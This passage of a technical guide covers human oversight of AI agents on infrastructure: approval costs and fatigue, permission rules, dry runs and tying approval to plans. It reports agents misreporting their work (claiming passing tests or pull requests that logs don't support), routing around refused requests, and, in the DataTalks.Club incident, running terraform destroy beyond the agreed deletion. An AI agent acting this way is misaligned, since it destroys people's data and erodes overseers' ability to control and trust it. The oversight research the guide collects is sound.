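where p is the chance that the action is unwanted, c is the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses), L is the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, and a is the cost of the interruption. Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer stops a share c of the unwanted actions, so the expected loss falls by p × c × L, and the operator pays a for that reduction.

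In a hypothetical case, one in 1,000 deletions of a production volume is unwanted, each unwanted deletion costs $50,000, and each approval request takes 30 seconds of a person whose time is worth $100 an hour, or $0.83. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a catch rate of 13.6% for paid testers. At that rate, each request saves an average of 0.001 × 0.136 × $50,000 = $6.80, about eight times what it costs.

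Restarting a pod in staging might lose 20 dollars (an invented figure) if the restart was a mistake. Asking for approval would then gain 0.001 × 0.136 × 20 dollars, or about a quarter of a cent, and would still cost 83 cents. Even if one restart in ten were a mistake, asking would gain only 27 cents. Nobody knows p or L precisely, but the gains in the two cases differ by a factor of 2,500, so rough guesses are enough to sort most actions. With p at 0.001 and the other figures unchanged, asking breaks even when the loss is about 6,100 dollars.

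A request can be well worth making and still leave most of the risk in place. For the production deletion, it lowers the expected loss from 50 dollars to 43.20. If the operator could do the deletion by hand in ten minutes, at a cost of about 17 dollars, and would be unlikely to make the same mistake, forbidding the agent to do it would be cheaper. A recovery window such as Railway's 48 hours may be better still, because it reduces L whether or not anyone reads the request.

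The catch rate also falls as requests multiply. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking about the production deletion gains 8.50 dollars at 17% and 2.50 at 5%. So 50 requests about staging restarts would cost 41.50 dollars in time and reduce the value of asking about the production deletion by 6 dollars. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) similarly found that people reviewing agents' code wrote 28% fewer comments as they approved more of it over time, although some of that drop may be justified trust.

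If a reviewer's attention declines quickly enough, asking for approval of every action is less safe than asking about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. A model scored 125 agent actions for risk, and the reviewer saw those above a threshold. When the reviewer judged all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. The real effect could be smaller, because a reviewer whose reliability starts at 17% can lose much less of it than one who starts at 100%. Asking about only the riskier actions still makes sense in that case, since requests about harmless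 actions take time even when they don't reduce attention.

### Rules that people write for themselves

How strictly an agent is supervised seems to depend a good deal on who supervises it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Together, these leave most of the variation unexplained, and "testing" is a much broader category than "delete a volume", so the study doesn't prove that people ignore risk. The results suggest that two engineers on the same cluster could end up with very different rules if each writes their own, and that a team would do better to agree on one set.

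Writing rules in advance should help, because people can think about them calmly before requests arrive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport and reading messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty-four of the participants decided whether to approve each action. For another 44, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The remaining 35 first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

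The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up, and they usually approved it then. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

The "ask" rules can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group also had to decide about every action. That group approved 40.3% of the overreach it saw, while the rule-writers approved 66.8%. If the rule-writers had approved at the lower rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the comparison group's 59.6%. Yan's design can't show why the rule-writers were more lenient. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. People in all three groups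 reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is evidently a poor guide to how well they were protected.

People also often departed from their earlier intentions. Before the simulated day began, participants said what they would want the assistant to do in a few example situations. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" to an action but later received a request to approve it because of an "ask" rule. Rule-writers approved 24 of these requests.

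The study has clear limits. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Among those assigned at random, the gap was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules. Nothing real was at stake either, and an engineer might take more care over a production database than a volunteer takes over an imaginary timesheet. However, developers aren't obviously more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

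An "ask" rule only helps if the person will sometimes refuse. "Never" is better when a task has no need for some class of action. Every private-information action in Yan's simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task needed, yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". Too many "never" rules can also cause problems, and in the study they blocked 11 actions that the task required. Yan suggests that an interface could show people sample requests before they settle on "ask", and that reversible actions could go ahead after a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

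### Placing the checks within a task

An agent that needs 30 steps to finish a task could stop for a check after each step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat this choice as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents and noticed that most followed the same routine. The person checks whether the result looks right and, if it doesn't, goes back through the steps to find where it first went wrong. The person then corrects that step, and the agent redoes everything from there.

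Their model gives each step a probability of success and assumes that once a step is wrong, all later ones are wrong too. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

**T(i, j) = confirm + P(all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]**

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and V is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The probability that the first error comes at step m is the probability that every step between the last check and m succeeded, times the probability that step m failed. Frequent checks add confirmation time, but with fewer checks it takes longer to find an error and there is more work to redo. The program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the shortest expected time.

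In one of their examples, a task has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the model places the remaining checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. Steps 1 and 2, which are the most likely to fail, each get their own check, while the more reliable steps 4 and 5 share one.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from catching early errors, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle of a task and made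 people 4.5% slower for late errors. The comparison covered only runs in which the agent made a mistake. Extra checks can only add time to a run without one, so they would save less than 13.54% with a reliable agent.

The model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, which is true when it fills a shopping basket but not when it deletes a volume. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the storage task, the obvious place for a check is between listing the claims and deleting the first one, because an error in the list is an early error and has not yet done any damage.

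People may also check one list of 12 deletions more carefully than 12 separate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, though the two figures don't measure the same thing, because people may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous. The approval should cover only the 12 claims on the list, and the harness should require a new approval if the agent tries to delete a thirteenth.

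### How rules loosen

Good approval rules tend to loosen over time. An operator in the middle of a task gets a request to approve something harmless and chooses the option to stop being asked. Each such choice is reasonable, but hardly anyone tightens the rules later.

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without asking for approval. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything passed to an interpreter such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the proportion of users with a very broad rule could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly half. 62% of users had either switched off permission checks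 at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The interpreter rules are the ones an operator is most likely to write by accident. A rule that lets Python run covers every command the agent could issue, because a Python program can start any other program, including `kubectl`. An operator may read the rule as permission only to run something like a script that formats a report. In the storage example, an operator who allowed Python on Monday to stop requests about a disk-usage chart would get no request on Thursday when the agent used a Python script to delete the claims. Anthropic had a reason to stress how badly people handle manual approval, since it published these numbers while promoting a replacement, a second model that reviews actions. But the figures describe settings rather than opinions, and they fit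 what practitioners say about themselves. A third (33.6%) of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which is probably an underestimate.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. Software that learns from past clicks could turn a few careless approvals into a permanent rule. They also point out that a refusal can be ambiguous. After one practitioner turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Similarly, an agent can get around a "never" rule that names one command if another command has the same effect.

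Developers can also loosen approval requirements deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that they do so only when an agent's record justifies it. Thareja and colleagues take the same view of Studio, which logs each failed run, whether the user asked the assistant for help, and how the next attempt went. They want that evidence before they let an agent resubmit a repaired workflow by itself. They had not yet collected any user feedback when they wrote.

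An agent can quickly build a good enough record on actions where a mistake does little harm, but it may never do so where a mistake does serious harm. With the invented figures for the production deletion, asking stops being worthwhile only when fewer than about one deletion in 8,200 is unwanted. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, being 95% confident of a rate that low would take about 25,000 consecutive deletions without a mistake, and few teams will ever delete that many production volumes. Making the deletion recoverable first and relaxing the approval rule afterwards is more realistic.

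## Checking the results an agent puts on the screen

Approval rules usually let an agent read from a cluster without asking, so nobody reviews the queries behind the tables and charts it displays. Operators rely on these displays to decide what to delete. An error in reading the data changes nothing on the cluster, but it can lead an operator to approve the wrong deletion because the displayed data seems to support it.

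### From the cluster to the screen

A result reaches the screen in five steps. The agent sends a query, receives the raw output, filters it with code, renders it as a table or chart, and summarises it in words. In the storage example, it could start with two queries, one for storage claims (`pvc`) and one for pods:

```
kubectl --context=test-eu get pvc -n staging -o json > claims.json
kubectl --context=test-eu get pods -n staging -o json > pods.json
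```

The `--context` option specifies which cluster kubectl contacts. Without it, kubectl uses whichever cluster its configuration file currently selects. The output doesn't include the cluster's name, so a table of claims from the wrong cluster would look normal if that cluster also had a namespace called staging.

A refused query can also look like a real answer. If the agent's account lacks permission to read scheduled jobs, the server returns an error message. If the script discards error messages, the screen shows an empty list, just as it would for a namespace with no scheduled jobs.

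Raw output can be incomplete. Many harnesses shorten long output before passing it to the model, and a program that calls the cluster's API directly may receive only the first page of a long list. If some volume claims are missing from the output, the agent overlooks a few it could have deleted. Missing pods are more dangerous because the agent then reports those pods' claims as unused. If someone approved deleting them, Kubernetes would delay the deletion only until the pods stopped.

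The two commands above avoid shortened output by saving everything to files, which a short program then reads:

```python
mounted = {v["persistentVolumeClaim"]["claimName"]
           for p in pods["items"]
           for v in p["spec"].get("volumes", [])
           if "persistentVolumeClaim" in v}
unused = [c for c in claims["items"]
          if c["metadata"]["name"] not in mounted]
```

The program lists a claim as unused if no pod refers to it. It finds 28 claims in use and 12 unused. The code has no bug, but the monthly job has no pod between runs, so its claim, `usage-history`, is among the 12.

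Neither rereading the code nor running it again would expose the mistake, and Kubernetes' own "Unused" mark relies on the same definition. The operator needs a source that records what will use a claim later. For scheduled jobs, one command prints each job with the claims in its definition:

```
kubectl --context=test-eu get cronjobs -n staging -o custom-columns=\
'JOB:.metadata.name,CLAIM:.spec.jobTemplate.spec.template.spec.volumes[*].persistentVolumeClaim.claimName'

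JOB             CLAIM
monthly-usage   usage-history
```

A job still needs `usage-history`, so the operator should take it off the deletion list. Programs scaled down to zero pods need the same check, because they too can have claims that no pod currently uses.

Rendering errors can hide things that the data contains. A table may show only the first 10 of 12 rows, or leave out the namespace, so that two teams' claims called "reports" look alike. Old data is harder to notice. A notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, keeps the chart from the last run even after someone edits the code above it. Live panels can also lag. nanohub-mcp's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, a guide for panel developers, describes software that reuses results for about five seconds, and for minutes while the panel's browser tab is hidden. An operator returning to that tab could see a claim listed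 as idle after a pod had started using it.

The summary can overstate what the agent found. The two queries show that no pod in the cluster referred to these 12 claims at 14:05, but they don't support the prediction that the claims are safe to delete.

### The agent's account and the log

The operator can compare the agent's summary with the harness's log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) made this comparison for 5,115 real coding sessions and found that, on average, an agent's final message referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions, too many to list in a useful message. The share of actions omitted was also only about 1.6 percentage points larger in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that omits many actions is a poor warning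 sign.

Unsupported claims are a bigger problem. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. In another it reported creating a pull request (a proposed code change), but the log showed that it had only inspected an automated test run and read configuration files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 agent claims against the logs by hand and found support for 36. Their sample can't show how often agents make false claims, because they chose it to cover every verdict a model judge had given, and the judge received only claims that simple text matching couldn't settle.

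They also found that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its final message resembled that plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and it can't show why this happens. But it suggests that if the agent in the storage task planned to check the scheduled jobs and then skipped that step, its summary might still read as though it had checked them. The operator can search the log for a query about `cronjobs`, and if there isn't one, the agent never looked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces should automatically mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verified.

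Some systems fill the operator's screen with data from records that the agent didn't write. In Pegasus AI Studio, as Thareja and colleagues describe it, a small read-only service monitors the workflow database and the scheduler and turns their state into a stream of events. Both the user interface and the agents read that stream, so a failed job appears as failed on the screen whatever the agent writes about it. However, an error in the service would mislead both the operator and the agent.

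*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a recorder that captures an agent's actual calls and their effects. Its monitor judges an action as allowed, in violation or unknown, with "unknown" used when the record is incomplete. A table of storage claims would benefit from the same third category. If the agent couldn't read the scheduled jobs, the accurate label for all 12 claims is "not checked".

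An accurate log shows which query ran and what it returned, but it can't show that the query was the right one. In the storage example, every log entry would be accurate.

### Faster checks and false confidence

Better displays should make it easier to find an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which works through a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

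In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in an online shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

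The second study compared three designs for summarising finished tasks. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who missed errors often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little besides that process.

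For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into one interface. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
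|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, according to a calculation from the published averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because people using the original also rejected two correct answers. The new interface helped people find the same number of errors faster, but it also made them more confident about the errors they missed.

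With only 12 participants, both effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. The tasks were also questions about things like prices and recipes, and an engineer who knows a cluster might be better at checking an agent's results.

The false confidence may be partly due to how the researchers filled in the new interface, though. They did it by hand, following the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence. A storage panel could easily have the same flaw and wrongly show a green "not in use" next to `usage-history`.

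The list of assumptions seems more promising, because it gives the operator something to disagree with. Reading "Assumes that nobody needs a claim that no pod refers to" would prompt the operator to ask whether the monthly job needs the claim. Participants liked the assumptions and said they would be more useful in everyday work than in the study. The study didn't test the assumptions separately, so it's unclear whether they help people catch errors.

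### When the display has buttons

If a panel has checkboxes and a "Delete selected" button, an operator who selects 12 rows and presses the button issues a command, even though they never see it as text.

MCP Apps is a standard way to build such panels. It extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The MCP documentation lists Claude, GitHub Copilot in VS Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products that support MCP Apps. The developer of a tool writes the panel's web page in advance. The harness, which MCP calls the host, displays the page inside the conversation and fills it with the tool's results. When the operator presses a button, the panel sends a tool call to the harness, which forwards it, without involving the model, to the program that provides the tool.

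The operator and the model may therefore have different information. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains that a tool can return text for the model and separate data for the panel. The operator might see all 40 claims sorted by size, while the model receives only a sentence saying that 12 are unused. If the operator then types "delete the top three", the model doesn't have the sorted list and may pick the wrong three, so it's safer to name the claims.

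Developers can also create tools that only the panel can call and that don't appear in the model's list of tools. If the operator deletes three claims with such a tool, the model may keep working from a list that still includes them. The panel can send the model an update, but the harness may not deliver it until the operator's next message.

The specification, by Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, became stable in January 2026. It is strict about isolating panels and much less strict about asking the user:

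| What the harness does | Status |
|---|---|
| Display the panel in a sandbox | Required |
| Block connections to web domains that the developer didn't declare | Required |
| Refuse a panel's call to a tool that isn't open to panels | Required |
| Ask the user before forwarding a panel's tool call | Optional |
| Ask the user before adding a panel's message to the chat | Optional |
| Show the user what a panel adds to the model's context | Optional |

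The panel can send a chat message in the user's role. Unless the harness requires the operator's approval first, the message would appear in the conversation as if the operator had typed it.

When it announced a new release in July, Model Context Protocol (2026) gave a stronger assurance that a panel's actions go through the same consent and audit process as a direct tool call. But that process may not include a confirmation prompt. If the operator once chose "don't ask again" for the deletion tool, the panel's button may also work without confirmation. An operator can check this by creating an empty storage claim and deleting it from the panel.

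Treating a button press as consent is reasonable for refreshing a table, where a second question would only add to approval fatigue. It is less reliable for a deletion, because the operator consents to the button's label, while the panel's code determines what the button does. The panel can also send a tool call without any click, for example to fetch new data, and the harness cannot tell from a standard call whether the operator clicked.

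The harness should therefore draw the confirmation for a destructive call itself, outside the panel's frame, and list the objects named in the call. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that a sandboxed panel can still display misleading content, and they advise harnesses to mark its boundary clearly. Hossain and colleagues add that the system should check again if an action's details change after the person reviews it.

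The call also has to identify its targets exactly. A button that sends "rows 1 to 12" can delete the wrong claims if the table has re-sorted since the operator ticked the boxes. A button that sends "everything unused" includes any claim that has become idle in the meantime. A cluster, namespace and name are not enough either, because someone may have deleted a claim and created another with the same name. Kubernetes gives every object a unique identifier (UID) that it never reuses. A delete request can include the expected UID, and the server rejects the request if the object's UID doesn't match.

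Even with all of this in place, the confirmation would list `usage-history`, correctly identified, among the 12 claims. Exact identifiers ensure that the operator deletes the claims shown in the panel, but they don't keep a claim that somebody needs, such as this one, off the list.

### A short routine

Before acting on a table or panel, an operator can make four checks:

1. Read the query in the harness's log, and make sure that it names the intended cluster and namespace.
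2. Find the time at which the cluster answered, which may be earlier than the time the panel appeared. Run the query again just before any deletion that nobody can undo.
3. Compare the totals with the cluster's own. The 28 claims in use and the 12 unused ones should add up to all 40 claims in staging, and the number of pods that the filter read should match the number in the namespace.
4. Take one independent reading from a source that could contradict the agent's conclusion. For the storage task, that means the definitions of the scheduled jobs.

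Only the last of these would protect the monthly job's data. A dry run wouldn't, because the deletion would work as the agent intended.

To check a list of 1,200 claims, an operator can run the command that lists scheduled jobs and their claims, which covers all 1,200 at once, and use a script to compare the two lists in seconds. If the operator instead checked 60 claims at random and found them all fine, up to about 5% of the list, or 60 claims, could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level.

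## Previewing a change before it runs

A preview shows what a command would change before anything changes. It can catch a wrong namespace, a mistyped resource, or a deletion that covers 40 claims instead of 12, and it often requires only one extra option on the command. But previews differ in how much of the real work they do, and an agent that writes "the dry run succeeded" could be referring to any kind of preview.

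### What each preview computes

In one of Kubernetes' two kinds of dry run, `--dry-run=client`, kubectl prints the object it would send without sending it. As Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* explains, the server therefore never validates the change or applies admission policies. An agent can get a preview with no errors for a change that its account has no permission to make.

With `--dry-run=server`, kubectl sends the real request, marked as a dry run. The server checks permissions, fills in default values, merges edits, applies admission policies and validates the result, but does not save it. It returns the object it would have saved, or an error. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the feature's design document, a dry run that tries to create an object under a name already in use fails as the real request would.

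A server-side dry run requires the same permission as the real change. A read-only agent therefore can't preview a deletion this way, and an agent that can preview one can also carry it out by omitting the dry-run option. Admission policies can check whether a request is a dry run, so an administrator could block every deletion from the agent's account except dry runs. The operator would then run the real command.

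For edits, `kubectl diff` compares the live object with the result of a server-side dry run and shows only the differences. It suits a change such as enlarging a storage claim. It works on configuration files that someone is about to apply, so it doesn't preview the deletion of a claim by name.

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files. It keeps a state file that lists the real resources it manages. The `terraform plan` command shows what Terraform would create, change or destroy, and HashiCorp states that planning changes no resources. By default, the command first updates Terraform's records from the cloud provider, and the training site KodeKloud warns that switching this off can produce a misleading plan. The update covers only resources in the state file, so if the file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything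 again.

A database can make the change for real and then undo it:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM bookings WHERE ended < '2025-01-01';
SELECT count(*) FROM bookings;
ROLLBACK;
```

An operator can preview a deletion by running it inside a database transaction and then rolling it back. Before the rollback, the database reports how many rows it deleted, and the operator can query any other table to see what else changed. Other users normally keep seeing the old data throughout. This is the most faithful of the preview methods, but the deleted rows stay locked until the rollback, which can stall a live application. In some databases, certain commands, such as dropping a table in MySQL, also take effect immediately and can't be rolled back.

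Slurm, which schedules jobs on many research clusters, has a more limited test. According to its developer, SchedMD, an option named in Apolo's *Testing my job* as `--test-only` validates a job script and estimates when the job would start, without submitting it. The test doesn't run the script's commands, so a script that deletes a shared directory can pass.

### kubectl's interactive delete

By default, `kubectl delete` doesn't ask for confirmation. Zaneski (2021), in *[RFC] Protecting users of kubectl delete*, proposed requiring it for the broadest deletions, after years of stories about accidental deletions. Other maintainers objected that existing scripts would break. One of them, Tim Hockin, suggested warnings and growing delays instead: "Don't break users, just annoy them." Another proposed asking for confirmation only when a person is at a terminal, but a colleague replied that some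 automated systems look like a terminal too. An agent's shell session can also be mistaken for a person at a terminal.

The Kubernetes maintainers eventually added an `--interactive` (`-i`) option to `kubectl delete`. The option became stable in version 1.30. Its design document, *KEP-3895* (2023), describes a user who wants to delete all the storage claims in one namespace with `kubectl delete --all pvc -n yournamespace` but types `pv` instead of `pvc`. Because `pv` stands for persistent volumes, which don't belong to any namespace, the command targets every volume in the cluster.

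With `-i`, the command works in three steps:

1. kubectl collects the matching objects and lists them.
2. It asks whether to continue, and any answer other than `y` cancels the deletion.
3. It collects the matching objects again and deletes only those whose UIDs match the list.

In the storage example, the operator would see something like this:

```
You are about to delete the following 12 resource(s):
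PersistentVolumeClaim/build-cache
...
PersistentVolumeClaim/usage-history
Do you want to continue? (y/n):
```

After the `pv` mistake, each line would begin with `PersistentVolume/`. This prefix is easy to overlook because the names of volumes that the cluster creates on demand usually start with "pvc-". The total at the top is a better warning for someone who expects 40 objects and sees several hundred. The design document's sample output doesn't show the cluster or namespace, so the operator has to check those separately.

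The UID check in the third step matters because the cluster can change while the operator reads the list. The check protects a claim created after the list appeared, including one that a colleague deleted and recreated under the same name. It doesn't protect an edited claim, because editing leaves the UID unchanged and, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*, the command doesn't check versions. If the owner of the monthly job adds a "keep" label to `usage-history` while the operator is reading, kubectl will still delete the claim unless an admission policy enforces the label.

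The designers considered asking the user about each object separately, with a "yes to all" answer for long lists. They rejected this partly because "yes to all" would approve objects the user had never seen.

Interactive delete protects people from their own mistakes, including when they run a command that an agent drafted. It doesn't restrict the agent, which can type `y` itself. Kubernetes (2025) describes a preferences file that turns the option on by default, but adding `--interactive=false` to a command overrides it. A cancelled deletion also returns the exit code for success, so an agent that checks only the code could report that it deleted the claims.

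### What previews leave out

A server-side dry run of the storage deletion lists 12 claims and reports no errors, but it doesn't show that the data behind them will be lost. Kubernetes first marks an object for deletion, and then controllers, background programs that bring the cluster into line with its saved objects, clean up. Under the default reclaim policy, that cleanup includes destroying the storage. A dry run saves no changes, so the controllers never start the cleanup.

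The preview for deleting a namespace lists only the namespace, but the real command also deletes everything inside it.

The operator can look up each volume's reclaim policy:

```
kubectl --context=test-eu get pv -o custom-columns=\
'NAMESPACE:.spec.claimRef.namespace,CLAIM:.spec.claimRef.name,POLICY:.spec.persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy'

NAMESPACE   CLAIM           POLICY
staging     usage-history   Delete
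```

The cleanup agent's sample role can't run this query, because volumes belong to the whole cluster and the role covers only staging. The operator has to run the query or give the agent read access to volumes.

Dry runs are similarly weak at predicting whether new software will work. Knative runs web services on Kubernetes, and its *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* notes that during a dry run no pods start and the cluster doesn't contact outside systems. A configuration with a misspelled software image name can therefore pass the dry run, and the software can still fail to start.

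Some clusters check requests with separate programs called webhooks. These may have side effects, such as writing to another system, so the server rejects a dry run unless the webhook's configuration declares that dry runs are safe. The rejection is not evidence for or against the change itself, but an agent may misread it as a failed deletion and try another method. The guarantee that a dry run has no side effects also depends on webhook authors making that declaration honestly.

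Previewing several changes together doesn't make them run as a single operation. When kubectl deletes 12 named claims, it sends 12 separate requests, according to the Kubernetes API documentation. If the seventh request fails, the first six claims are already gone.

Previews also go out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents a benchmark of 66 tasks on agents that check something and then act after it has changed. Its combined countermeasures reduced vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. Two changes can also conflict even when both previews are accurate. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical service that runs on three nodes and needs at least two. Two agents each get approval to take a different node out of service. Either change would be safe alone, but together they leave the service with one node.

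### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of 26 February 2026, a coding agent destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club's course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. To save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. The agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate.

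At about 10 p.m. Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` without reviewing the plan himself. Terraform began creating a long list of resources, although the infrastructure already existed. When he saw the list and asked why, the agent explained that Terraform had no record of the existing resources. That record, the state file, was on his old computer. He cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

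Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, and he didn't notice.

The agent then said it couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop it. But the state file now listed the production system. At about 11 p.m. the command ran with automatic approval and destroyed the database and its automated snapshots, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers.

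Grigorev discovered the loss when he found the course platform down. Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He wrote that without the snapshot, the older courses' data would have been permanently lost.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicate resources but not the deletion. While the old state file was missing, `terraform destroy` could have removed only the duplicates. Once the file was restored, the command could also delete the original database.

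A preview could have exposed both problems. The 10 p.m. plan showed that something was badly wrong, but Grigorev saw the list of new resources only when Terraform was already creating them. A plan for the destroy command, made from the restored state file, would have listed the production database, but automatic approval removed the pause in which he could have read it. He had agreed to remove some duplicates, and that agreement was taken to cover a different command that could destroy far more.

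Grigorev no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself, and he has added deletion protection and separate backups. This extra work seems reasonable for a small team that changes its infrastructure a few times a week.

### Tying approval to the preview

Reading a preview protects the operator only if the command that runs afterwards makes the changes in the preview. Running `terraform apply` on its own doesn't ensure this, because Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the operator read. Saving the plan to a file solves the problem:

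```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
terraform show change.tfplan
terraform apply change.tfplan
```

The last command performs only the operations in the file. It doesn't ask for confirmation, because Terraform treats passing the file as approval, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. That works well when a person passes the file, but an agent with permission to run the command can approve its own plan. The harness therefore still has to ask the operator to approve the plan, and that approval should cover only that file.

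Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was created. If the agent at DataTalks.Club had saved a destroy plan before it swapped the state files, Terraform should have rejected that plan afterwards. A plan saved after the swap would have listed the production resources, and Terraform would have destroyed them unless someone had read the plan first and stopped it.

A log entry that records only who approved a change doesn't identify what they approved. Adding the file name isn't enough, since an agent could overwrite the file after the operator reads it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a hash of whatever the reviewer approved. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and practically any edit changes it. A separate program holds the credential for the action, compares the stored hash with the hash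 of what is about to run, and refuses to act if they differ.

The scheme fails if the agent can reach the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands with access to the user's credentials. Their only evidence comes from replaying 271,035 recorded cases from code review, translation and writing assistance to check that the records could be reconstructed. They haven't compared the design with an approval system in use.

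KedgeFlow, a design by He and Yu, ties each single-use permission to an exact action, target and set of parameters. An agent with approval to take a test node out of service can't use that permission on a production node, and two agents can't both use it. If the reply gets lost, the permission still counts as used, so the agent can't use it to repeat the action. In one test, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions produced exactly one success per permission. He and Yu tested the design against a mock target on one computer and showed that a permissive policy would still authorise a harmful action.

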